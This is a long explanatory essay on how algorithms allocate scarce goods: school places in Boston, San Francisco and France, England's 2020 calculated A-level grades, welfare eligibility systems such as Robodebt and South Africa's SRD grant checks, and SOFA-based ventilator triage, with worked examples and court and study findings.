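The reform can make a district's reported results look worse. Suppose that i1 and i2 both play safe under the old mechanism, with i1 listing s1 first and i2 listing s2 first. They get the same places that deferred acceptance would give them, but the district can report that two out of three children got their "first choice". With honest lists and deferred acceptance, it would have to report that none did.

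### How much do officials decide?

The assignment depends on schools' priority orders as well as families' lists. Suppose that s1 moves i3 to the top of its priority order because i3 has a brother there, while every family's list stays the same. Deferred acceptance now gives i3 a first choice, s1, instead of a last choice, and sends i1 to s3.

Lotteries matter just as much, because a category such as "lives nearby" can leave hundreds of children tied for a few dozen seats. Districts draw random numbers to order them. If the three schools had no priorities and used a single draw, the first child drawn would get their first choice, the second would get whichever remaining school they preferred, and the third would get the school that was left. Each child would end up at s3 in two of the six possible orders, so no one could tell from the lists alone which child would go there.

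Deferred acceptance is also efficient when all schools rank children in the same order. The swap between i1 and i2 is therefore lost because schools are allowed to rank children differently, which a district may have good reasons to permit.

The mathematical guarantees hold whatever the priorities are. A system could be stable and strategy-proof even if a school put its donors' children first. From 1989 to 1999, Boston ran a version of its old mechanism with racial quotas, and the city could change those quotas without changing the rest of the procedure. Proofs about an algorithm can therefore show that parents have no reason to lie, but not that the priorities are fair.

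### San Francisco gives up its lottery

San Francisco introduced a matching algorithm in 2011 because its neighbourhoods were heavily segregated and it wanted its schools to be less so. By 2018 the schools had become less diverse, and many were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. The Board of Education voted to redesign the system.

In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) investigated what had gone wrong by interviewing 13 parents, analysing 128 Reddit posts and examining the 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. They found widespread strategic behaviour, distrust and stress. In theory, parents had no reason to do anything but list their real preferences, but a proof of this does little for parents who have not seen it or do not believe it.

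Robertson and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the designers' assumptions about families. The theory assumes that each family already has a ranking of all the schools. Real families have to visit and research them, which takes time that some parents do not have, and a place across the city is of little use to a parent who cannot get a child there every morning. Families therefore did not have the same choices, even though they all filled in the same form. Robertson and colleagues also cite Zoë Hitzig's objection that the theory treats an assignment in which every child gets their first choice as ideal, when a district may care more about integration.

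The interviews are better evidence of frustration than of what poor families face. All 12 parents who completed the background survey lived in households where someone had a university degree, and only one reported a low income. The study also cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of letting families choose. If families of different backgrounds apply to different schools, any rule that follows their lists will tend to separate their children.

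Irene Lo, Itai Ashlagi and their colleagues, who have worked with the district since 2019, used past applications to estimate what families want and then simulated several policies in search of a better one. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the summary of results they published in November 2026. No policy was best on every count. Limiting each family to a zone and reserving some seats reduced the concentration of minority pupils in high-poverty schools and kept children close to home, but it restricted choice. Keeping citywide choice, with reserved seats and priority by distance, could reduce segregation further but made assignments less predictable.

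The board approved a plan with zones in 2020, but the lottery was still running six years later. On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 to replace it with a guaranteed place at a school near home. Families could still apply to language programmes and some other schools. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that parents had shown more support for an alternative that preserved more choice. The board plans a final vote in April 2027, and the new rule would start with the 2028–29 school year.

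"Where your child goes to school should not come down to luck," the district told families. A neighbourhood rule is more predictable than a lottery, but it assigns places by address, which wealthier parents can choose and poorer ones often cannot. The district has promised to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved. Many parents have doubts, and Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that they expect to hate the replacement even more.

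### Parcoursup and the French protests

School-leavers in France apply to higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup. In 2026 it had more than 25,000 courses and a record 1,046,000 candidates, 66,000 more than in 2025, according to LaLIST's *Rapport : Parcoursup 2026* (2026).

Candidates list the courses they want but do not rank them. A committee for each course ranks its applicants, and the platform sends out offers in that order. Candidates with several offers choose one and release the others, which then go to applicants further down the rankings. This resembles deferred acceptance with the roles reversed, since the courses make the offers and the candidates reject them. But candidates have to respond by hand over several weeks, while everyone ranked below them waits.

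In *Parcoursup*, a statement for the French computer science society, Alayrangues (2026) calls this slowness artificial, because a computer could finish the main phase in a few minutes if all candidates ranked their choices at the start. The platform's ethics committee has also repeatedly recommended earlier ranking. In 2023 and 2024, the platform asked candidates to rank their remaining choices, but only in early July, when it made little difference.

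In autumn 2026, school pupils and students protested for weeks. The overall results hardly explain the protests, since 93.7% of new school-leavers received at least one offer, up from 93.5% in 2025 (News Tank, *Parcoursup 2026*). But the wait for offers was much worse than this rate suggests. In mid-July, 126,652 candidates still had no offer, while more than 83,000 places were open in about 6,000 courses (Garoscio, 2026, *Parcoursup*).

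Alayrangues argues that the protesters were wrong to blame the matching software, because France has fewer places than people who want them and software cannot create more. The July figures partly support her, since filling every open place would still have left over 40,000 candidates without one. They also suggest that many open places were in courses the candidates did not want or could not easily attend. Her society has an interest in defending software, but her recommendation to rank choices earlier would at least shorten the wait.

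The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. A course committee may combine marks and other information using its own formula, which applicants often don't know. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2020 that courses must publish their criteria. For eight years, the ethics committee has been asking for clearer explanations, and it holds the individual courses responsible, not the national platform. The rankings that largely determined the results often weren't public, even though the matching step was.

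The state sets some of the priorities openly. Regional education authorities fix quotas for students on scholarships, and the ethics committee credits these quotas with improving access. RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026) reports that a note from the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute, identified a technical flaw: some courses missed their quotas, while others gave scholarship students "excessive priority". The researchers propose adjusting the priorities as candidates accept and refuse offers, instead of fixing them beforehand.

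On 20 October the higher education minister, Philippe Baptiste, offered major changes on transparency but dismissed calls to abolish Parcoursup as "chemically pure" demagoguery, according to Boursorama's *"Transparence" de Parcoursup* (2026). Six days later the government promised to replace the platform in 2028. The Ministère de l'Education nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup* also promises clear, public criteria for every course and an explanation of each refusal from 2027, along with 15,000 extra places. A student union called the offer "crumbs", according to Times Higher Education's *France to replace admissions platform after weeks of protests* (2026).

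When the prime minister convened the reform committee on 9 November, youth organisations refused to sit alongside far-right members of parliament and UNI, a right-wing student group, according to Le Café pédagogique's *Comité Parcoursup* (2026). Whatever the committee proposes, a new platform would still need a ranking of applicants for each oversubscribed course.

### England's calculated grades

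England's dispute in 2020 was about the grades themselves. On 18 March the government cancelled the summer's exams because of COVID-19. As the exam regulator Ofqual explains in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), each student would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual had to work out how to estimate those grades. The method mattered a lot for A-levels, the exams taken at about 18, because most university offers require particular grades.

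Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual worried that some teachers would be more generous than others and that grades overall would rise sharply. It therefore used a statistical model to fix how many of each grade a school could award. In simplified form, the share of pupils at a school who would get grade k in a subject was

C_k + r(q_k − p_k)

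Here C_k is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The terms q_k and p_k are the shares predicted from national patterns for this year's pupils and for the earlier ones, based on exams they had taken when younger. The term r is the proportion of this year's pupils who had such earlier results. The program then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils and nobody there has recently got an A*, the top grade. National patterns predict an A* for 5% of this year's pupils and 3% of the earlier ones, and everyone has earlier results, so r is 1. The formula gives 0 + (5% − 3%) = 2%. That is 0.4 of a pupil, so the best chemist in the school would probably get an A at most, however good they were. Similarly, if one pupil in 20 had usually failed, the formula tended to fail whoever the teachers had ranked last.

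Ofqual used teachers' grades where a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, because past results would have been too erratic to rely on. For slightly larger groups, it combined teachers' grades with its statistical model. This was statistically sensible, but it favoured schools with small classes, many of them private.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions and about 2% were higher. Pupils protested, and on 17 August Ofqual abandoned the formula. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Many more applicants then met the conditions of their university offers, so there was a shortage of university places instead of top grades.

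Critics said the formula punished poor pupils, but the averages are less clear. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups overall. At A and A*, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils, while at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones. But group averages don't show whether individual pupils got the right grade. Even if Ofqual had matched the national distribution perfectly, it could still have given the wrong grade to an exceptional pupil at a school with weak past results.

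Deferred acceptance also lets other people affect a child's result, since a neighbour's sibling priority or lottery number can keep the child out of a school. But it starts from the family's own preferences, and losing a lottery implies nothing about the child's ability. Some philosophers recommend lotteries for similar reasons when predictions are uncertain. An English pupil's grade was supposed to certify that pupil's own achievement, but it depended on the results of earlier pupils at the same school. The formula had already fixed how many top grades the school would get, so working harder could at best have moved the pupil above a classmate in the teachers' ranking.

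## What happens when software decides who qualifies for welfare?

Welfare payments usually differ from kidneys or places at a popular school, which go to someone else when one person is refused. If the law promises a payment to everyone below a certain income, each of those people has a right to it, and refusing one of them does not pass the money to another. The supply is still limited, but mostly because a government has set a budget. More than four million people stopped receiving American food aid between July 2025 and April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Over 4 million people are no longer receiving food aid* (2026). The decline began in the month that a law overhauling the programme passed, and was not caused by a shortage of food.

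Governments use software to decide who is eligible for welfare, how much each person gets, and whose claims to investigate. Choosing whom to investigate can do harm, even though it looks the least dangerous of the three because a flag is only meant to prompt someone to read the file. Australia built a system that could issue debts to people whose claims were flagged without anyone reading their files.

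### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared these reports with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match, a program sent the recipient a request to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named, which could be a whole year, and recalculated every payment.

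Suppose, in simplified numbers, that Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December. She then stops work to study, and from January to June she earns nothing and receives a student payment of A$500 a fortnight. Students may earn A$400 a fortnight before the payment falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Mia has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

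Her employer's total for the year is A$26,000. The program divides this by 26 fortnights to get A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the months when she was studying. On that income, her payment should have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$200. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,900 in all. A 10% penalty raises the bill to A$4,290.

Deanna Amato's case was similar. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment, and the program averaged her pay over the whole year. This method assumed that people's income was stable through the year. Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, found that among recipients who had earnings, this was true of fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and no more than 10% on any of the payments he studied.

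Officials had used averaging before, but sparingly. According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, whose overview is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under the new scheme, officials planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone.

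It also had reason to know that this was unlawful. The Social Security Act bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and in 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

The scheme was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for three more years. Amato took a test case to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner,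 Catherine Holmes, as finding "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She was nearly as critical of the ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, which had done nothing to stop the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk and that the officials received no explanation for high scores.

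The model put people under suspicion, but a legal rule caused most of the financial damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and the authority held that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and left €200 of their own share unpaid could have to return the whole €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders on weak evidence and denied them an affordable repayment plan.

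Some of the best-known cases did not start with the model. In one Dutch case, a fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. A lawyer for some of the families, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

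### Arkansas and the hours of care

In Arkansas, software set how much home care people received. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and older people to wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to set their weekly hours of care. After that, the nurse asked a long list of standard questions, and a program used the answers to sort people into groups, each with its own number of hours.

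Colin Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Slightly different answers to a handful of questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. When people asked why they had lost care, the nurses could only say that the computer had decided.

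Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and forced the state to explain the calculation. The software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Nobody had noticed the error until lawyers made the experts work through individual cases. In 2018 a state judge threw out the system because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the new rule.

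One weakness of the old method was that two nurses could give different numbers of hours to people with the same needs. The program treated identical answers identically, but for the same reason it would repeat a coding mistake in every case where the faulty code applied.

### South Africa counts a deposit as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23), less than half of what the government estimates a person needs for food alone. In the High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) describes how people applied. Under regations from April 2022, they could apply only online. A program searched for them in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid,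 and checked with their bank how much money had come in that month. If the two sources conflicted, the bank's figure prevailed. Anyone above the income limit, now R624, was refused.

The bank check could not distinguish wages from other deposits. Suppose Thandi earns R400 from cleaning and her brother pays R300 into her account for their mother's medicine. The program counts all R700 as her income and refuses her, although R300 of it is not hers to spend. The databases caused other errors because they still listed people whose circumstances had changed. A 2021 report cited in the judgment estimated that the checks used at that time wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%.

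Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the best-known measure of the damage, a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million, but the two figures are not quite comparable. According to the judgment, 16 million people benefited in the grant's early stages, while 5.6 million is the number of approvals in April 2022. Approvals had stood at 10.9 million a month earlier, so the new regulations roughly halved the number. The regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software was not the only cause. After a legal settlement raised the limit to R624, approvals recovered to 8.3 million by March 2023.

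The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible, but only 14 million applied in March 2023, so at least 4.3 million eligible people did not apply. Bank checks cannot explain that, but an online form might, since many poor South Africans have no smartphone or reliable internet connection.

The R33.6 billion budgeted for 2024/25 would pay only eight million people R350 a month for a year. Paying all 18.3 million the current R370 would cost about R81 billion. Judge Leonard Twala concluded that the state kept the checks to hold down the number of recipients. The National Treasury denied this, saying the checks prevented fraud and that no other method could verify incomes as reliably.

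In January 2025 Twala struck down the online-only rule, both automated checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He also defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, so Thandi would qualify. He agreed that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but his order did not specify a replacement for the checks. The methods that remain in the regulations, a declaration and a questionnaire, rely on applicants telling the truth.

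The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports the state's argument that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a serious objection to having an official decide every case, but a weaker objection to letting people explain a deposit, since the state could keep the bank check and send only disputed results to an official.

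The state also told the court that wrongly rejected people could appeal. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case replied that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. The appeal process barred new evidence and repeated the same checks, so it would have rejected most people whether or not the original decisions were right. The high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that those decisions were right.

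Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the court decides.

### How much was the software's fault?

Of these four systems, only the Dutch one used machine learning. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper. In each case, officials took something easy to measure and treated it as what the law required them to assess.

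| Case | What officials measured | What they took it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Total pay over a year or a job | Pay in each fortnight |
| Netherlands | Missing proof of a parent's contribution | No right to any allowance |
| Arkansas | Answers to standard questions | Hours of care needed |
| South Africa | Money entering a bank account | Income |

Human clerks following the same rules would have made most of the same mistakes, and in the Netherlands they did. A ban on algorithms would have left the Dutch repayment rule and South Africa's definition of income in place, and both governments would still have had a reason to spend less.

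Software greatly increased the scale, though. Australian officials could review about 20,000 files a year by hand, which limited how many people a bad method could hurt. Automation removed that limit, along with the officer who might have phoned Mia and learned within a minute that she had been studying. It also let the government easily demand proof from hundreds of thousands of people at once, while each of them still had to find old payslips on their own.

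Errors that save money probably last longer. An auditor can find an overpayment in the accounts, but when someone is wrongly paid nothing, there is no payment to audit. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so the debts looked like evidence that the scheme was working.

### Amsterdam's careful attempt

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Its Smart Check model was meant only to flag welfare applications for investigation, and a caseworker would still make the decision. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) followed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, left out nationality, gender and age, and hired outside reviewers. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

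Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Its developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

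The developers had corrected the model on past cases, but the correction did not carry over to new applicants. The training data also came from earlier investigations, so the model could learn only about the kinds of people officials had already chosen to investigate. Amsterdam's precautions partly worked, because the city found the problem during a short trial and stopped. But it then went back to caseworkers, whose own bias few cities measure as closely.

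### Togo pays people by phone

A programme in Togo shows that a crude prediction can still help if the alternatives are worse. When COVID-19 arrived, the government wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no register of household incomes. Its scheme, Novissi, first paid informal workers in and around the capital, identified by their occupations in the voter register. For the countryside, the government worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly on a different method.

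*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that used software to choose who received cash aid. The researchers used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative districts. They then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards. With the answers, they trained a model to predict living standards from patterns in phone use, such as how often people called and how they topped up their credit. People in the chosen cantons could register by phone, and the system paid those with a predicted consumption below US$1.25 a day. Roughly 140,000 people received about US$13 to US$15 a month for five months.

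In the researchers' comparison, the phone model missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic options the government was considering, but 9% to 35% more than methods that need a full social register, which Togo did not have. These are relative differences, so the model still missed many people. If a geographic rule missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss between 47 and 58.

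People without phones were especially likely to miss out on payments, and a poor person whose phone use looked like a richer person's had no obvious way to prove the model wrong. But Novissi paid out new money, so people it wrongly excluded were left as they had been before. They didn't lose a payment they were living on or face an accusation of fraud. The same error rates would be much harder to defend in a permanent scheme that gave everyone below a certain income a legal right to the money.

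Some of the same researchers later studied the payments in a randomised trial, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023). In surveys, people who got the cash reported better food security and mental health than those who did not, but the researchers could not detect these gains in phone data. Phone records could help tell richer people from poorer ones, but they were little use for detecting whether someone's life had recently improved or got worse. A welfare agency could not rely on them to update eligibility every month.

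### Food aid and Universal Credit in 2026

American states have a new financial reason to automate. The federal government used to pay the full cost of food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million people. Under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost. The national error rate in 2025 was 10.62%. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) describes how states have responded. Michigan uses a tool called MiCARA to look for mistakes before officials approve a case. Nevada and West Virginia have each spent about $1 million on software that scores cases by risk, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning.

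The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. The federal government measures those separately. A state can therefore improve its error rate by demanding more paperwork, even if some eligible families give up. A tool that helps caseworkers reach the official target may do nothing for those families, or may harm them.

In all three states with tools in use or on the way, officials say caseworkers will keep making the decisions, which is a real difference from Robodebt. How much this protects people depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much time caseworkers have to check. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a tool catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so a busy caseworker who assumes the flags are right will be wrong about three-quarters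 of them.

Michigan reported that its MiCARA tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly. Its earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. Officials later reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Nevada says its new software has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems that states are buying as untested.

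Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and is testing a model on live cases to select claims for review. The department's fairness analysis of the advances model, dated February 2024, found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this only after campaigners made a freedom of information request. The department said a member of staff always makes the final decision. But an advance is a loan for people who cannot manage the five-week wait for their first payment, so a delay for review can leave them short of money for food or rent even if the request is approved.

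## Can an algorithm decide who is treated first in a disaster?

Australia could cancel its unlawful debts years after issuing them, but a hospital that gives its last ventilator to the wrong patient can't correct the mistake once another patient has died. Triage means sorting patients when more arrive than staff can treat at once. A medic at a train crash may have a minute for each casualty, no medical records, and no idea how many people are still inside.

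Even an agreed principle can be hard to apply at that speed. In *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, Segal imagines two patients who both need a brain scan at once. One may be having a stroke, and the other may be bleeding inside the skull after a car accident. Everyone agrees that the more urgent case should go first, but the staff still have to work out which case that is.

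Ambulance crews therefore use rules simple enough to remember. Under START, a common American scheme, a responder asks everyone who can walk to move aside and gives them green tags, for minor injuries. The responder then checks each remaining person's breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple command. Anyone who fails a check gets a red tag, for immediate treatment, and anyone who passes them all gets a yellow tag and waits. But a person who still isn't breathing after the responder opens their airway gets a black tag, and the crew moves on. START departs from the sickest-first principle here because treating someone who will almost certainly die could take time needed to save someone else.

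### Ranking patients for a ventilator

American hospitals have separate rules, called crisis standards of care, for disasters that exhaust their intensive care beds or ventilators. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than half of US states adopted a points system for such shortages during COVID-19. Nineteen states based theirs on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA).

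SOFA gives each of six systems 0 to 4 points according to how badly it is failing: lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure. The total runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. European doctors devised it in 1994 to describe how ill patients were, and others later used it to predict who would die.

Three invented patients need the same ventilator. Lena's SOFA score of 8 comes from her lungs (3), blood pressure (3) and kidneys (2). The table shows each patient's SOFA tier under three state schemes described in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021). The last column uses a points system, popular with hospitals, that adds points for SOFA score, other illnesses and age. Throughout the table, a lower number means higher priority.

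| Patient | Age | Other illnesses | SOFA | Pennsylvania tier | New York tier | Maryland tier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 30 | None | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Omar | 52 | Minor | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Ruth | 82 | Major | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |

Pennsylvania's tiers give the ventilator to Ruth. New York's put Ruth and Omar level, and the state recommends a lottery between equals. Maryland's tiers can't separate the three, and the points system chooses Lena. (Pennsylvania and Maryland also moved some people with serious chronic illness down the order, which might have cost Ruth her place.)

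### How well does SOFA predict death?

Miller and colleagues studied 111,885 intensive care stays in 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Across the whole population, SOFA, a score that measures organ failure, helped predict which patients would die in hospital. In the top tier of Pennsylvania's triage system, 3.8% of white patients died in hospital, compared with 50.1% in the bottom tier.

SOFA did much worse on the kind of patients it would have to rank in a pandemic. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 people, about 90% of them with COVID-19, who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. They built their models on data from 12 of the hospitals and tested them on the other ten. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, SOFA ranked the pair correctly 54% of the time in the test hospitals. New York's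 three-tier system was correct 51% of the time, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

One likely reason for the gap is that only about a third of Miller and colleagues' patients were on ventilators. A mildly ill patient is easy to tell from a dying one, but triage means choosing among people who are all ill enough to need a ventilator.

Adding age raised the figure to 62%. Hermsen and colleagues' combined score is

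0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

which gives Lena 11.1, Omar 15.8 and Ruth 21.6, the reverse of their order on SOFA alone. The data show why. Among patients under 40, SOFA predicted that 13% would die and 5% did. Among those over 80, it predicted 14% and 31% did. Some of that last figure may reflect decisions to stop treatment, since the researchers counted a move to hospice care as a death. And 62% still means getting 38 pairs in every 100 wrong, which is a weak basis for refusing anyone a ventilator.

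### Errors by race

In Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients, so SOFA was overestimating the risk of death for Black patients. The kidney score seems partly responsible. It is based on the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients with equal kidney function.

Miller and colleagues estimated that in a severe shortage these schemes could wrongly lower the priority of up to 15.6% of Black patients. They reached this figure by relaxing the cut-off for Black patients until those who qualified for a bed had the same adjusted odds of death as white patients who qualified, which took two points. If Lena were Black, this correction would move her into New York's top tier. The estimate may be too high, though, because it compares averages across everyone who qualifies, including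 people with scores near zero whom no cut-off would exclude. The relevant risk for rationing is that of patients close to the cut-off.

Miller and colleagues note that Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier in 2021 among emergency department patients. Ashana worked on both studies. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compares SOFA with two rival scores, partly on the same records that Miller and colleagues used. It reports that all three predicted too many deaths, especially for African American and Hispanic patients. Switching to another standard score would therefore not obviously help.

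The evidence from COVID-19 patients is thinner. During one surge, doctors scored 498 intensive care patients in case they had to ration care. According to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be placed in the lowest priority group. Those patients might have been sicker, so this alone doesn't prove the score was wrong. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* comes closer to testing this. In that study, Black COVID-19 patients had higher SOFA scores than white patients but did not die significantly more often.

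Adding age to the SOFA score corrects only a little of this. In Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals, 12.0% of Black patients' spells on life support ended in death. SOFA alone had predicted 13.6%, and SOFA with age had predicted 13.4%.

### The objection from disability rights

Even a perfectly accurate score would send some disabled people to the back of the queue, because some disabilities shorten lives or make recovery less likely. *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) describes the disability advocate Ari Ne'eman's argument that treating people alike despite their medical differences is valuable in itself, even if fewer people survive. He also argues that a hospital known to exclude certain groups will lose their trust.

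Indiana, Kansas, South Carolina and Tennessee had given him grounds for worry by starting the pandemic with plans that barred some groups of patients from ventilators outright. The ethicists Douglas White and Bernard Lo also opposed these exclusions, but they still supported ranking patients by expected survival.

SOFA scores the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates speech and movement, among other things. Someone who has never been able to speak can therefore be scored as if their brain were failing.

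On age, the official response was firm. Hermsen and colleagues report that many states removed it from their plans because of guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. This protects Ruth from losing a ventilator merely for being 82. But age had been doing two jobs. In the points system it expresses a value, that people who have had less life should come first. In Hermsen and colleagues' formula it is only a clue to who will survive. A state can consistently reject the value and keep the clue, and one that drops both should expect more deaths. (Govind Persad, a co-author of that study, also helped devise the complete lives system, which favours the young, but the survival figures don't depend on his view.)

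### Splitting the supply

In 2015 a New York task force considered giving health workers priority for ventilators. It decided against this because in some communities they might have left none for anyone else, including children. Pathak and his co-authors think the problem came from using a single priority list. If every ventilator is allocated in the same order, any group at the top can take them all.

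Their alternative is a reserve system, which divides the supply into categories and gives each its own order of priority. A hospital could put health workers first for a tenth of its ventilators and ignore occupation for the rest. It could also open some to all patients regardless of their chances of survival, which would bring the system closer to Ne'eman's position.

The order in which officials fill the categories matters more than it seems. Suppose a health department has ten doses of a drug for 20 people who want it, ranked by medical risk, and reserves two of the doses for people from poor areas. The people ranked 2nd, 6th, 12th, 15th and 18th live in those areas.

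| Doses given out first | Open doses go to | Reserved doses go to | Recipients from poor areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 6 | 2 |
| Open | 1 to 8 | 12, 15 | 4 |

If the reserved doses are allocated first, the same ten people get the drug as if there were no reserve. Filling the open category first doubles the number of recipients from poor areas, and the people ranked 9th and 10th no longer get the drug. A press release could describe either version as "20% reserved for poor areas". Pathak and colleagues found that officials who run reserve systems often misunderstand the effect of this order, and have sometimes achieved the opposite of what they intended.

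More than a dozen states and local authorities reserved shares of their early COVID-19 vaccines. MIT News reported that Tennessee distributed 85% of its doses statewide, sent 10% to disadvantaged areas and kept 5% for local outbreaks. The Massachusetts plan recommended setting aside 20% for hard-hit, vulnerable communities.

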